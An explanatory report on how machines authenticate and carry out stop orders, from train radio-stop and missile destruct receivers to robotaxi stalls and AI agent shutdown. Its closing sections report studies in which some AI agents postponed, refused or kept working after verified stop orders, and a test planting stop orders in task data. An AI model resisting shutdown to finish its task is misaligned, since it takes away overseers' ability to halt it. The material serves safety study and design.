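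This method is weak because the machine holds the key. If a thousand drones share one key, an enemy who captures one drone can extract the key and forge stop orders to all the others. Giving each drone its own key solves this, but then the operator has to calculate and send a thousand codes to stop the fleet.

A digital signature avoids the problem by using two keys. The operator signs with a private key, and each machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Capturing a drone therefore doesn't help anyone forge an order, and one signed broadcast can stop every drone. A signature would also have prevented a researcher from impersonating an agent's owner by taking the owner's display name on Discord, provided the harness checked it. Some experimenters have left this check to the AI model instead.

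Signatures are longer than authentication codes, which matters on a slow emergency link. At 160 bits a second, a typical 128-bit code takes 0.8 seconds to send and a common type of signature, at 512 bits, takes 3.2 seconds. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge this 512-bit type. The replacement that the US government standardised in 2024 is at least 2,420 bytes long and would take about two minutes to send on the same link.

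### Checking that an order is new

Neither method prevents replay, since a recorded order still carries a valid code or signature. *Elecbrakes Updates EB2, VM1, ELBC2000* (gHale, November 2026) reports that a wireless brake controller for trailers had this weakness, among others, and that an attacker could gain control of the trailer's brakes. The manufacturer has issued an update.

Designers have several ways to make an old order invalid, and each can also cause a missed stop.

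| What the order contains | How the machine checks it | How a genuine order can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The time | It must be recent by the machine's clock | Either clock is wrong |
| A counter | It must be higher than in the last accepted order | The operator's system restarts from an old backup and reuses low numbers |
| A random number that the machine has just sent | It must match | The link from the machine to the operator is down |
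| The number of the current mission | It must match | The operator has the wrong mission number |

An inaccurate clock can make a machine reject genuine stop orders. Suppose a machine accepts orders up to 30 seconds old, but its clock is two minutes fast. Every genuine order will seem at least two minutes old, and the machine will ignore it. Many drones set their clocks by satellite, so an attacker who forges satellite signals might cause this error deliberately.

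An attacker can defeat a counter by blocking and recording a genuine stop order, then transmitting it the next day. This works if the machine has accepted no later order, because the number is still new.

The mission number suits stop orders well because replaying an order to a machine that has already halted does nothing, so the order only needs to become invalid before the machine starts again. If the operator and machine agree on a new number before each mission, they need neither an accurate clock nor a reply during the mission. Someone could still record an order and send it later in the same mission, but the operator will usually still want the machine to stop.

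### Looking after the keys

Operators can lose keys, and keys can expire. In December 2018 an expired certificate, a file used to verify a key until a set date, disabled Ericsson software in mobile networks. Millions of O2 customers in Britain lost data service for most of a day, although nobody had attacked the network.

Keeping a spare copy of a key makes losing it less likely but gives a thief a second target. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being out of reach in an emergency and a 0.1% chance of being stolen, adding a second copy cuts the chance of having no key within reach from 1% to 0.01% but roughly doubles the chance that a thief gets the key, to 0.2%.

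Splitting the key improves both figures. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to do this using the fact that two points determine a straight line. The key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and three people each receive one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. With the same percentages for each point, the key is unavailable about 0.03% of the time, as with the three lease issuers, and a thief obtains it about 0.0003% of the time. Sending the order takes longer, though, because two people have to respond first.

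### When to obey a doubtful order

Sometimes a machine receives an order that it cannot verify, because it has no way to check orders or because the check has failed. Under the earlier rule for doubtful signals, the machine should obey if the chance that the order is genuine exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm from a false stop and *H* the harm from a missed one. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

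This strongly favours obedience, but authentication is still needed because an attacker can make an order less likely to be genuine by sending more forgeries.

| Forgeries per genuine order | Chance that an order is genuine | Cost of obeying everything | Cost of ignoring everything | Cost of a check that rejects 1% of genuine orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
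| 10 | 9% | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2% | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 200 | 50 | 0.5 |

The costs are per genuine order, and the last column assumes that no forgery passes the check. An attacker who sends 40 forgeries for every genuine order makes the machine halt needlessly 40 times. If the attacker sends more than 50, then under the rule the machine should ignore all unverified orders, so the attacker has disabled the stop order without jamming the link. Similarly, one of Schneier's readers predicted that mass abuse of the Polish signal would lead railways to disable automatic braking.

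The table also helps explain why open designs last so long. Without forgeries, a check only adds a new way for a genuine order to fail. On the figures above, a check becomes worthwhile once there is more than one forgery for every two genuine orders. American railroads know of no forged command to an end-of-train device, but a genuine command has failed. In October 2018 a Union Pacific freight train ran away in Wyoming and crashed, killing two crew members. The magazine Trains reported that an end-of-train device had failed to respond to an emergency brake command. Safety investigators also criticised standards that allowed a long delay before the crew was warned of a communications failure.

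A replacement that protected against forgery but lost more genuine commands could kill people. Still, past forgeries are a poor basis for deciding whether to add a check, because an attacker can start sending forged commands in an afternoon, while the railroads need years to replace 70,000 devices.

Where a short pause does little harm, a machine can pause on an unverified order while it asks the operator to confirm. If a one-minute pause does 0.02 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for obeying falls from 2% to 0.04%, and an attacker would have to send 2,500 forged orders for every genuine one to make obeying a mistake. The machine still needs a default for when the operator doesn't answer.

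### Emergency stops in European train control

In the European Train Control System, the control centre attaches an authentication code to the movement authorities it sends to trains by radio. Emergency stop messages reportedly carry no such code. *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication Protocols* (Tom Chothia and colleagues, 2017) discusses this exception. Presumably the designers wanted nothing to delay an emergency stop or cause the train to reject it.

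The threshold supports this choice as long as forgeries are rare. A missed stop may send a train into an obstruction, which is worse than the delay a forged stop causes. A forged movement authority could also cause a collision, so the system protects permission to move more strictly than orders to stop. However, Chothia and colleagues found that an attacker who recorded enough traffic could eventually exploit a weakness in the code to forge a movement authority.

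Emergency stop messages travel over GSM-R, so a forger has to get past the radio network's security, which Chothia and colleagues considered weak. Poland is preparing to use this system on its main line from Warsaw to the south. The radio tests there ended successfully in October 2026, and tests of the train control system come next, according to netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026). A prankster with $30 of equipment would find this system much harder to abuse than radio-stop, but a capable attacker might still manage it.

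### Destroying a rocket by radio

The stop order for a rocket that strays off course is usually a command to destroy it. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters flew on until a range safety officer on the ground destroyed them by radio. Missing a genuine order could kill people in a town, while obeying a false one would irreversibly destroy an expensive vehicle.

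For decades, American flight termination receivers responded to combinations of audio tones. In March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, crashed in California after receiving a termination signal. The signal reportedly came from another test range, whose staff did not know the aircraft was flying. In November 2001, a missile used as a practice target was also destroyed by mistake. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists both accidents among the reasons for a new system with encrypted digital commands.

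Encryption hides a message's contents and does not strictly prove who sent it, but here it serves nearly the same purpose, because a sender without the key is very unlikely to produce something that decrypts to a valid command. The design also protects against missed stops. Each vehicle has two receivers, and the messages include extra data for correcting errors caused by interference. If both receivers fail, a separate circuit issues a command that the designers chose for that case.

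The first aircraft with the production equipment flew in July 2010. By March 2011, Tow counted about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure. That record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4% per operation. It is also weak evidence of how the equipment would perform in a real emergency, because a normal flight ends without a termination command.

In principle, a receiver could also use the vehicle's position to judge whether an order was genuine. A safety officer has little reason to destroy a vehicle that is on course, so a signal during normal flight is probably a mistake. But a faulty navigation system may show that the vehicle is on course while it heads for a town, and the receiver would then reject a genuine order to destroy it.

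Many newer rockets can destroy themselves without a command from the ground. An onboard computer, separate from the one that steers, compares the rocket's position with preset limits and triggers the destruction if the rocket crosses them. SpaceX first used such a system operationally in February 2017. A rocket with no command receiver cannot receive a forged order, but controllers also cannot stop it for a reason that the programmers did not foresee.

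### Nuclear missiles

Test missiles carry destruct receivers, but operational nuclear missiles do not. This is odd because a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union obliged each country to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons launched by accident or without authorisation.

The Strategic Air Command refused to fit its missiles with receivers for a self-destruct command because the Soviet Union might find a way to send that command to every missile in flight, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). If the receivers had been fitted, a single stolen secret could have protected the Soviet Union from American retaliation.

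In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Frankel argued that good design could meet this objection. Satellites would relay the order, and he calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in a high orbit would be enough. The order would be a random 32-bit number, stored in the missile and at a control centre. An enemy could not work it out from earlier orders, because nobody would have transmitted any.

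A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could broadcast them all quickly. Frankel therefore limited how many attempts the missile would accept. With 100 attempts, an enemy has about two chances in 100 million of guessing the number. Even an enemy who made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles would have about one chance in 43,000 of destroying any of them.

Limiting attempts to enter a stop code is normally risky, because an attacker can use them up with wrong guesses and block the genuine order. The risk is smaller for a missile, because the country it threatens wants the order to get through. For most other machines, a longer code is better, since guessing a 128-bit code is infeasible even without a limit on attempts.

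The missile would regularly need new codes, in case a spy had copied the old one. Frankel proposed sending each new code in disguise, using a second random number that both ends already held:

1. The missile base compares the code 011010 with the key 110110 and writes 1 wherever the digits agree and 0 wherever they differ. The result is 010011.
2. It sends 010011, from which an eavesdropper without the key can learn nothing about the code.
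3. The control centre makes the same comparison between 010011 and its copy of the key, and recovers 011010.

This works only if both ends keep the key secret and never use it twice.

Espionage remained the harder problem. A spy at one missile base could compromise only the missiles there, but sites higher up the chain of command hold more codes. Frankel suggested storing codes at separate sites and splitting each code so that no site held all of it. He conceded that no principle could reduce the risk to zero. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who thought a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

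His last safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. The government would send this code after an irrevocable decision to go to war, making stolen destruct codes useless. But the disable code also has to reach the missile, possibly during an attack that has wrecked communications. The government could send it before launching, but would then lose the chance to correct a mistake. A rogue officer who obtained the disable code could also make an unauthorised launch unstoppable.

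The receiver is worth having if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm it causes. The expected harm it prevents is the chance of an unauthorised launch, multiplied by the chance that the destruct order would work and the harm that would be avoided. The expected harm it causes is the chance of an authorised launch, multiplied by the chance that the enemy has usable codes and the harm of losing the missiles. Frankel thought many people would conclude that the two kinds of launch had been about equally likely during the Cold War. If the harms were also equal, the receiver would be worthwhile whenever it was more likely to work than to be compromised.

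The Strategic Air Command had reason to consider the harms unequal, because stolen codes might disable much of the force, while a mistaken launch might involve one missile. But that one missile could start a nuclear war. The comparison also omits deterrence, since an enemy who believed it had the codes, even wrongly, might be more willing to attack. Frankel deals convincingly with the risk of an enemy guessing the codes, but his answer to espionage depends on the disable code arriving in time.

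### Who may stop and who may restart

For an order to restart, the risks are reversed. Obeying a forged order can cause the harm that the stop was meant to prevent, while ignoring a genuine one only prolongs the halt. If the worse mistake is again 50 times as bad as the other, the machine should restart only if the chance that the order is genuine exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. The same machine can therefore reasonably halt on a doubtful order but require strong proof before restarting.

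Factories have long made machines easier to stop than to restart. Anyone may press an emergency stop button, but releasing the button does not restart the machine. Before maintenance, each worker puts a personal padlock on the power switch, and the machine cannot run until every worker has removed theirs. Similarly, under European train control, a stopped train needs a movement authority with a valid code before it can move again.

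A strict restart rule makes each false stop more disruptive, though. If the only person who can restart a remote pumping station lives six hours away, a prankster who halts it causes at least six hours of lost pumping. An operator who lets many people stop a machine should therefore make sure someone who can restart it is always available.

When a stop is irreversible, as with a missile, the stop order itself needs the strict check because there is no restart to protect. Frankel also proposed that different people should control launching and destroying at any level of command without authority to decide on a launch. Otherwise, a crew that launched a missile without permission could also decide not to destroy it.

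### The soldier who waited for his commander

People also have to decide whether a stop order is genuine. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. His superiors forbade him to surrender and promised to come back for him. After the war ended, aircraft dropped leaflets that included a surrender order from the Japanese general in the Philippines. Onoda and his three companions examined the leaflets and decided they were forgeries. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the men's families, and the men still on the island dismissed those too.

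Some suspicion was reasonable, since armies do drop false leaflets. But Onoda seems to have given too little weight to the harm that could follow from dismissing a genuine message. He and his companions went on raiding the islanders for food and supplies and killed as many as 30 people. Two of his companions died in gunfights, the second in 1972. He also explained away each piece of evidence separately, although a deception involving leaflets, letters, newspapers and search parties over nearly three decades would have been very elaborate.

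In February 1974 a traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him that the war was over. Onoda replied that he would stop only if a superior officer ordered him to. The Japanese government located his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, by then a bookseller. In March Taniguchi travelled to Lubang and read him the order to cease operations, and Onoda obeyed. His original orders had no expiry date, and if Taniguchi had died in the war, there might have been nobody left whose order Onoda would have believed.

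## What counts as a safe stop when stopping can do harm?

A machine that accepts a stop order still has to stop without hurting anyone. Some grinding machines hold the workpiece with an electromagnet, so cutting all power could throw it across the workshop. Factory engineers have therefore long distinguished several ways of stopping.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. Schneider Electric defines them by what happens to the power supplied to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that move the machine.

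| Category | What happens | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A slow conveyor belt, which friction stops almost immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | A large saw, whose motor can brake a blade that would otherwise spin on |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm that holds a part still while a worker loads the next one |

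According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, designers may use categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a fault could start it again.

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. An arm working inside a car body could then hit the door frame. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, and one robot manual, *A Glossaries*, specifies that power goes off after one second or once the arm stands still. The time limit ensures that power goes off even if faulty controls fail to slow the arm. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* does not count the controlled slowing in a category 1 stop as safety-relevant, so people near the machine have to rely on the power cut that follows.

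### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets out what an emergency stop must do:

- A single human action triggers it, and it overrides every other function of the machine except protective ones, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire.
- It ends dangerous movement without creating additional hazards. This may mean keeping a magnet or a brake powered, or shutting down in a set order.
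- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command works in the meantime, and the reset does not itself start the machine.
- A person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what will happen as a result.

The last rule puts the burden of working out a stop's effects on the designer, who has time to do it, unlike someone who has just seen a colleague's sleeve go into the rollers. ISO excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and forbids designers to use the stop button as a substitute for guards.

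### Shutting down in the right order

Suppose a chemical plant slowly feeds one liquid into a stirred tank of another, and the two react and give off heat. A safe shutdown goes as follows:

1. Close the feed valve, so that no more of the first liquid enters.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling water running until the liquid already in the tank has reacted.
3. Check that temperature and pressure have fallen.
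4. Stop the stirrer, then the cooling.

If a tank's stirrer stops before the inflow does, liquid can collect without reacting. When somebody switches the stirrer back on, the liquid may react all at once and burst the tank.

Perez describes the layers of protection in plants. Operators respond to alarms, an automatic system of sensors and valves takes over if a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and containment handle what the first two fail to stop. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state, which requires a suitable default for each part. For the tank, one spring should close the feed valve when power fails, and another should open the cooling valve.

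An attacker can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, which could have kept them from shutting the plant down when needed. Perez notes that the malware was discovered only because it shut the plant down by accident.

An emergency shutdown can make things worse, as it did at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The reactor was already unstable when operators pressed the emergency button and the control rods began to descend. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

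The reactors at Fukushima shut down correctly when the earthquake struck in March 2011. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of what it produces at full power, so a stopped reactor is safe only while its cooling works. The tsunami knocked out the cooling, and three cores melted.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A walking robot uses its motors to balance, so cutting their power immediately (a category 0 stop) makes it fall. A 70 kg robot lands roughly like an equal weight dropped from table height, and it may hit the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop is better because the robot can crouch or sit before its power goes off. This doesn't work if the stop was triggered by a fault in the balance control, so people still have to stay farther away than the robot's height.

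Boston Dynamics gives programmers two stop commands for its four-legged robot Spot. One cuts motor power at once, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground first. Spot also needs a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the program that controls the stop button. If the heartbeat stops, Spot starts to settle after one time limit and cuts motor power after a second, even if it hasn't finished settling.

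ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was developed around arms bolted to the floor. In 2025 an ISO working group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively. Without an agreed standard, each maker has to justify its own safe state, and the simplest way to do that is to keep people away from the robot with a fence.

### When hundreds of cars stop at once

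A driverless car that can no longer drive safely is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the kerb, but getting there can do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. It had misread the collision and was trying to pull over. It should have stayed where it was, although a car that stops on a level crossing should move off it.

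A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe for a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sent a remote worker a confirmation request and waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that this caused no notable problems for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

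Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo said some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, which numbered at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

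A modest rise in requests can immobilise much of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share remote staff who can answer 40 requests a minute.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Under a minute | Very few |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |

These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

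*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to a burning building, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting the company's chief executive about it. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

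Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests, so the hotline for getting stalled cars moved failed at the same time as the cars. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, which prevented new trips but did not clear the streets. The order in which staff free the cars can also matter, because some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school.

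Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems right because each car did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests.

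### The regulators' response

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It had been preparing them since 2024, so they were not simply a reaction to the power cut. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a closed zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out of it. Being able to order a fleet to leave is usually more useful than being able to order it to halt. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

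Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. But under the definition in the Assembly's paper, an immobilised car is one that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a street for 20 minutes, receives its confirmation and drives on would apparently not count, nor would 96% of the long stops in the power cut. The utilities regulator's two-minute measure includes these stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential.

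The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August. Other authorities have acted on similar complaints. Texas will require licences and emergency plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, publicly called on developers to address a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders.

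### Later cases in 2026

On 31 March more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police said nobody was hurt. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. If that was the cause, a default meant to protect passengers stranded them on an expressway at night. China suspended new permits for driverless cars, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and has since resumed issuing them in some cities (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

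*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A machine that has to travel to its safe state needs to keep enough energy for the trip.

Floods stranded several more cars on 18 November, and Waymo paused its service at around 11 am. It had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, it announced a pause before the next storm arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Pausing early means fewer rides, but the cars can still reach a parking place, whereas a stop order sent after water covers the road can only keep a stuck car where it is.

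### A safe state for a software agent

A software agent can stop at once, but doing so can leave work half done. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, at five records a second. It copies each record, checks the copy and then deletes the original. A stop order arrives while it is working on record 6,001.

| Response | Time taken | Where the records end up | Main danger |
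|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent at once | None | 6,000 in the new database, 3,999 in the old one, one perhaps in both | A billing program charges one customer twice |
| Finish the current record | Up to 0.2 seconds | 6,001 in the new database, 3,999 in the old one | Programs that read only one database miss thousands of customers |
| Roll back | About 20 minutes | All 10,000 in the old database | The agent keeps acting, and may overwrite changes that customers have made since the move |

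The order of the steps matters here, as it does in the chemical plant. If the agent deleted each original before writing the copy, a kill between the two steps would destroy a record. When the agent writes the copy first, the worst result is a duplicate, which a simple comparison of the two databases will find.

Finishing the current step works only if the step is small and leaves the system in working order. If the company's programs cannot work with customer records split across two databases, the smallest safe step is moving all the records. A better plan is for the agent to copy all the records without deleting any. Ordinary software then switches the company's programs to the new database in a single action, and somebody deletes the old records a week later. Killing the agent at any moment before the switch leaves the old database complete. The designer would still have to carry over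 any changes customers made during the copying.

Rolling back is the most thorough option, but the agent often shouldn't be the one to do it. An agent stopped for corrupting records should not spend another 20 minutes writing to the database to undo its changes. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as emailing a customer that their account has moved.

Databases can do part of the job themselves. Within one database, a program can group changes into a transaction, which the database undoes automatically if the program disappears before finishing. Killing the agent is then harmless. With two databases, both must make the change or neither, which resembles the problem of the two generals. Gray described the usual solution, two-phase commit, in the same 1978 notes that made the generals famous:

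1. A coordinating program asks both databases to prepare the change.
2. Each saves the change without making it final, and promises to accept the coordinator's decision.
3. If both have promised, the coordinator records a decision to go ahead and tells both. Otherwise it tells both to cancel.

If the coordinator fails after both databases have confirmed they can commit but before it sends its decision, neither database can safely proceed or cancel. Both keep the affected records locked until the coordinator recovers. An AI agent that somebody may need to kill should therefore not be the coordinator. The coordinator should be separate, conventional software that keeps running when the agent stops.

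For an ordinary stop, it is usually best to let the agent finish a small step and leave any rollback to people or conventional software. If the operator suspects that the agent is compromised, or if each second it keeps running does serious harm, it is better to kill it at once, even if that means some repairs afterward.

### Why the grace period needs a fixed limit

An agent that is allowed to finish a step after being told to stop may find reasons to continue. For example, it may finish updating a record, then move on to the related invoice and its payment, because leaving the payment half processed would be worse than leaving the record unfinished. Each extension can be reasonable by itself, but the agent may still be working an hour later. In some experiments, models have delayed a stop to finish their task.

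The remedy is a time limit that the agent can neither extend nor restart. The harness starts a timer when the stop order arrives and kills the agent when time runs out, whatever state the work is in. Conventional software has long worked this way. Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in isolation, sends a program a shutdown request and by default kills it if it is still running after 10 seconds. Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of such programs, has a default limit of 30 seconds.

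How long to let a step finish before stopping the agent depends on the work. Suppose leaving a record half-finished does 100 units of harm and each further second of the agent's activity does one. Waiting another second is worthwhile only if the step has more than a 1% chance of finishing in that second. A step that normally takes 0.2 seconds and is still running after five is probably stuck, so a limit of a few seconds is enough. The operator should set the limit before the agent starts, because neither of them is well placed to judge how long to wait in an emergency.

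The harness should also restrict what the agent can do during the grace period. In the example, the harness might accept only a command to delete the original of record 6,001, so the agent could do little with the ten extra seconds except finish that step.

A single stop command with a fixed limit also fits ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing the button. An operator who wants to kill the agent immediately could press it again, as many programmers do when a program responds slowly to a keyboard interrupt.

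### Starting again

Restarting can be as dangerous as stopping. In March 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in Texas while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, ISO 13850 allows people to reset an emergency stop only at the device that triggered it, and only after they have removed the hazard. Someone who has to walk to that device has a chance to notice an arm still caught in the machine.

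Many software systems automatically restart programs that stop. Kubernetes does this by default, on the assumption that the program crashed, so an agent that somebody has killed may be running again within seconds. A stop order therefore needs to leave a mark that blocks every automatic restart until a person removes it.

Before removing it, that person should find out what state the work is in. For the customer records, this means listing which are in the old database, the new one, both or neither. They should also check the agent's saved conversation, which may still contain the instruction or mistake that made the stop necessary. If it does, starting a fresh session with a written account of the remaining work is safer than resuming the old one.

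## Do AI agents stop when they are told to?

A harness can end an agent's run regardless of what the model outputs. But many stop orders reach the model as text, and then whether the agent stops depends on the model's next output. Perez points out that even a firm instruction is only one of the considerations that affect what the model does. Two studies from 2026 measured how often models stop when told to.

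### Stop orders inserted into recorded tasks

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a test:

1. Take a recorded task, including the agent's messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the record at some point and insert a stop order.
3. Give the shortened record to a model as if the model had done the work so far, and see what it does next.

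The study used 50 records from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in open-source programs, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent. Seven models each received six different stop orders at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials.

One order was only a request to stop. The others also included a reason: a human overseer wanted an emergency halt, resources were needed for a failure elsewhere, a scheduler had issued a shutdown signal, the team had cancelled the task, or the agent had used 95% of its text budget.

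Each order carried a digital signature. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key and allowed the model to stop, postpone, refuse, or request a check of the signature. If the model requested a check, software outside its control checked the signature and reported the result, and the model decided how to respond.

| | Stopped | Postponed, refused or kept working | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
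| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Biyani and colleagues report the middle column as non-compliance. The last column contains empty or incorrectly formatted replies, which also would not have stopped a harness that requires a valid reply. Together, these failures account for nearly one in ten orders on Terminal-Bench 2.

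Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest non-compliance rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Its rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9%, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence of a good result on another. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol never exceeded 0.3%.

### Why the models carried on

Another AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, agents called the order suspicious in 39% of these replies, put the task first in 22%, said the work was nearly finished in 5%, and gave no reason in 24%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in more than half. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior, so these figures are only a rough guide.

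Most of the replies that called the order suspicious came from Qwen. Few of these replies came after the model had used the check that could have shown whether the order was genuine. Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the orders that mentioned a failure elsewhere. Such orders look rather like scams, because they are urgent messages about an unrelated emergency.

Some models treated the order to stop as a deadline for finishing their work. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

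In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that had a usable label, the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone", apparently by mistake. A harness would have failed to recognise that agreement, much as OpenClaw's harness failed to recognise Summer Yue's orders.

The signature check removed doubts about the sender, but models sometimes confirmed that an order was genuine and still did not follow it. Kimi K3, for example, verified an order for a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, but a high share is expected because the models checked most orders in that setting. Across all three settings, the published rates imply about 300 such cases among some 40,000 verified orders, or a little under 1%. This rate hardly matters to an operator who sends one stop order a month,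 but at a company that stops thousands of agents a day, dozens would keep running each day after confirming that the order was genuine.

### Removing the check

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2, with no signature, no named operator and no way to check. In a separate test, they planted the overseer's order in data the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or code file. Nobody with authority had sent these orders, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

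| Model | Stopped, with check | Stopped, no check | Stopped for the overseer's order, no check | Stopped for the same order planted in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
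| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |

Removing the check raised Fable 5's reported non-compliance from 0% to 23%. Part of that rise comes from a change in scoring, because replies that neither stopped nor continued the work counted as non-compliant only in the runs without a check. When every failure to stop is counted in both sets of runs, the rate rises from 6% to 23%.

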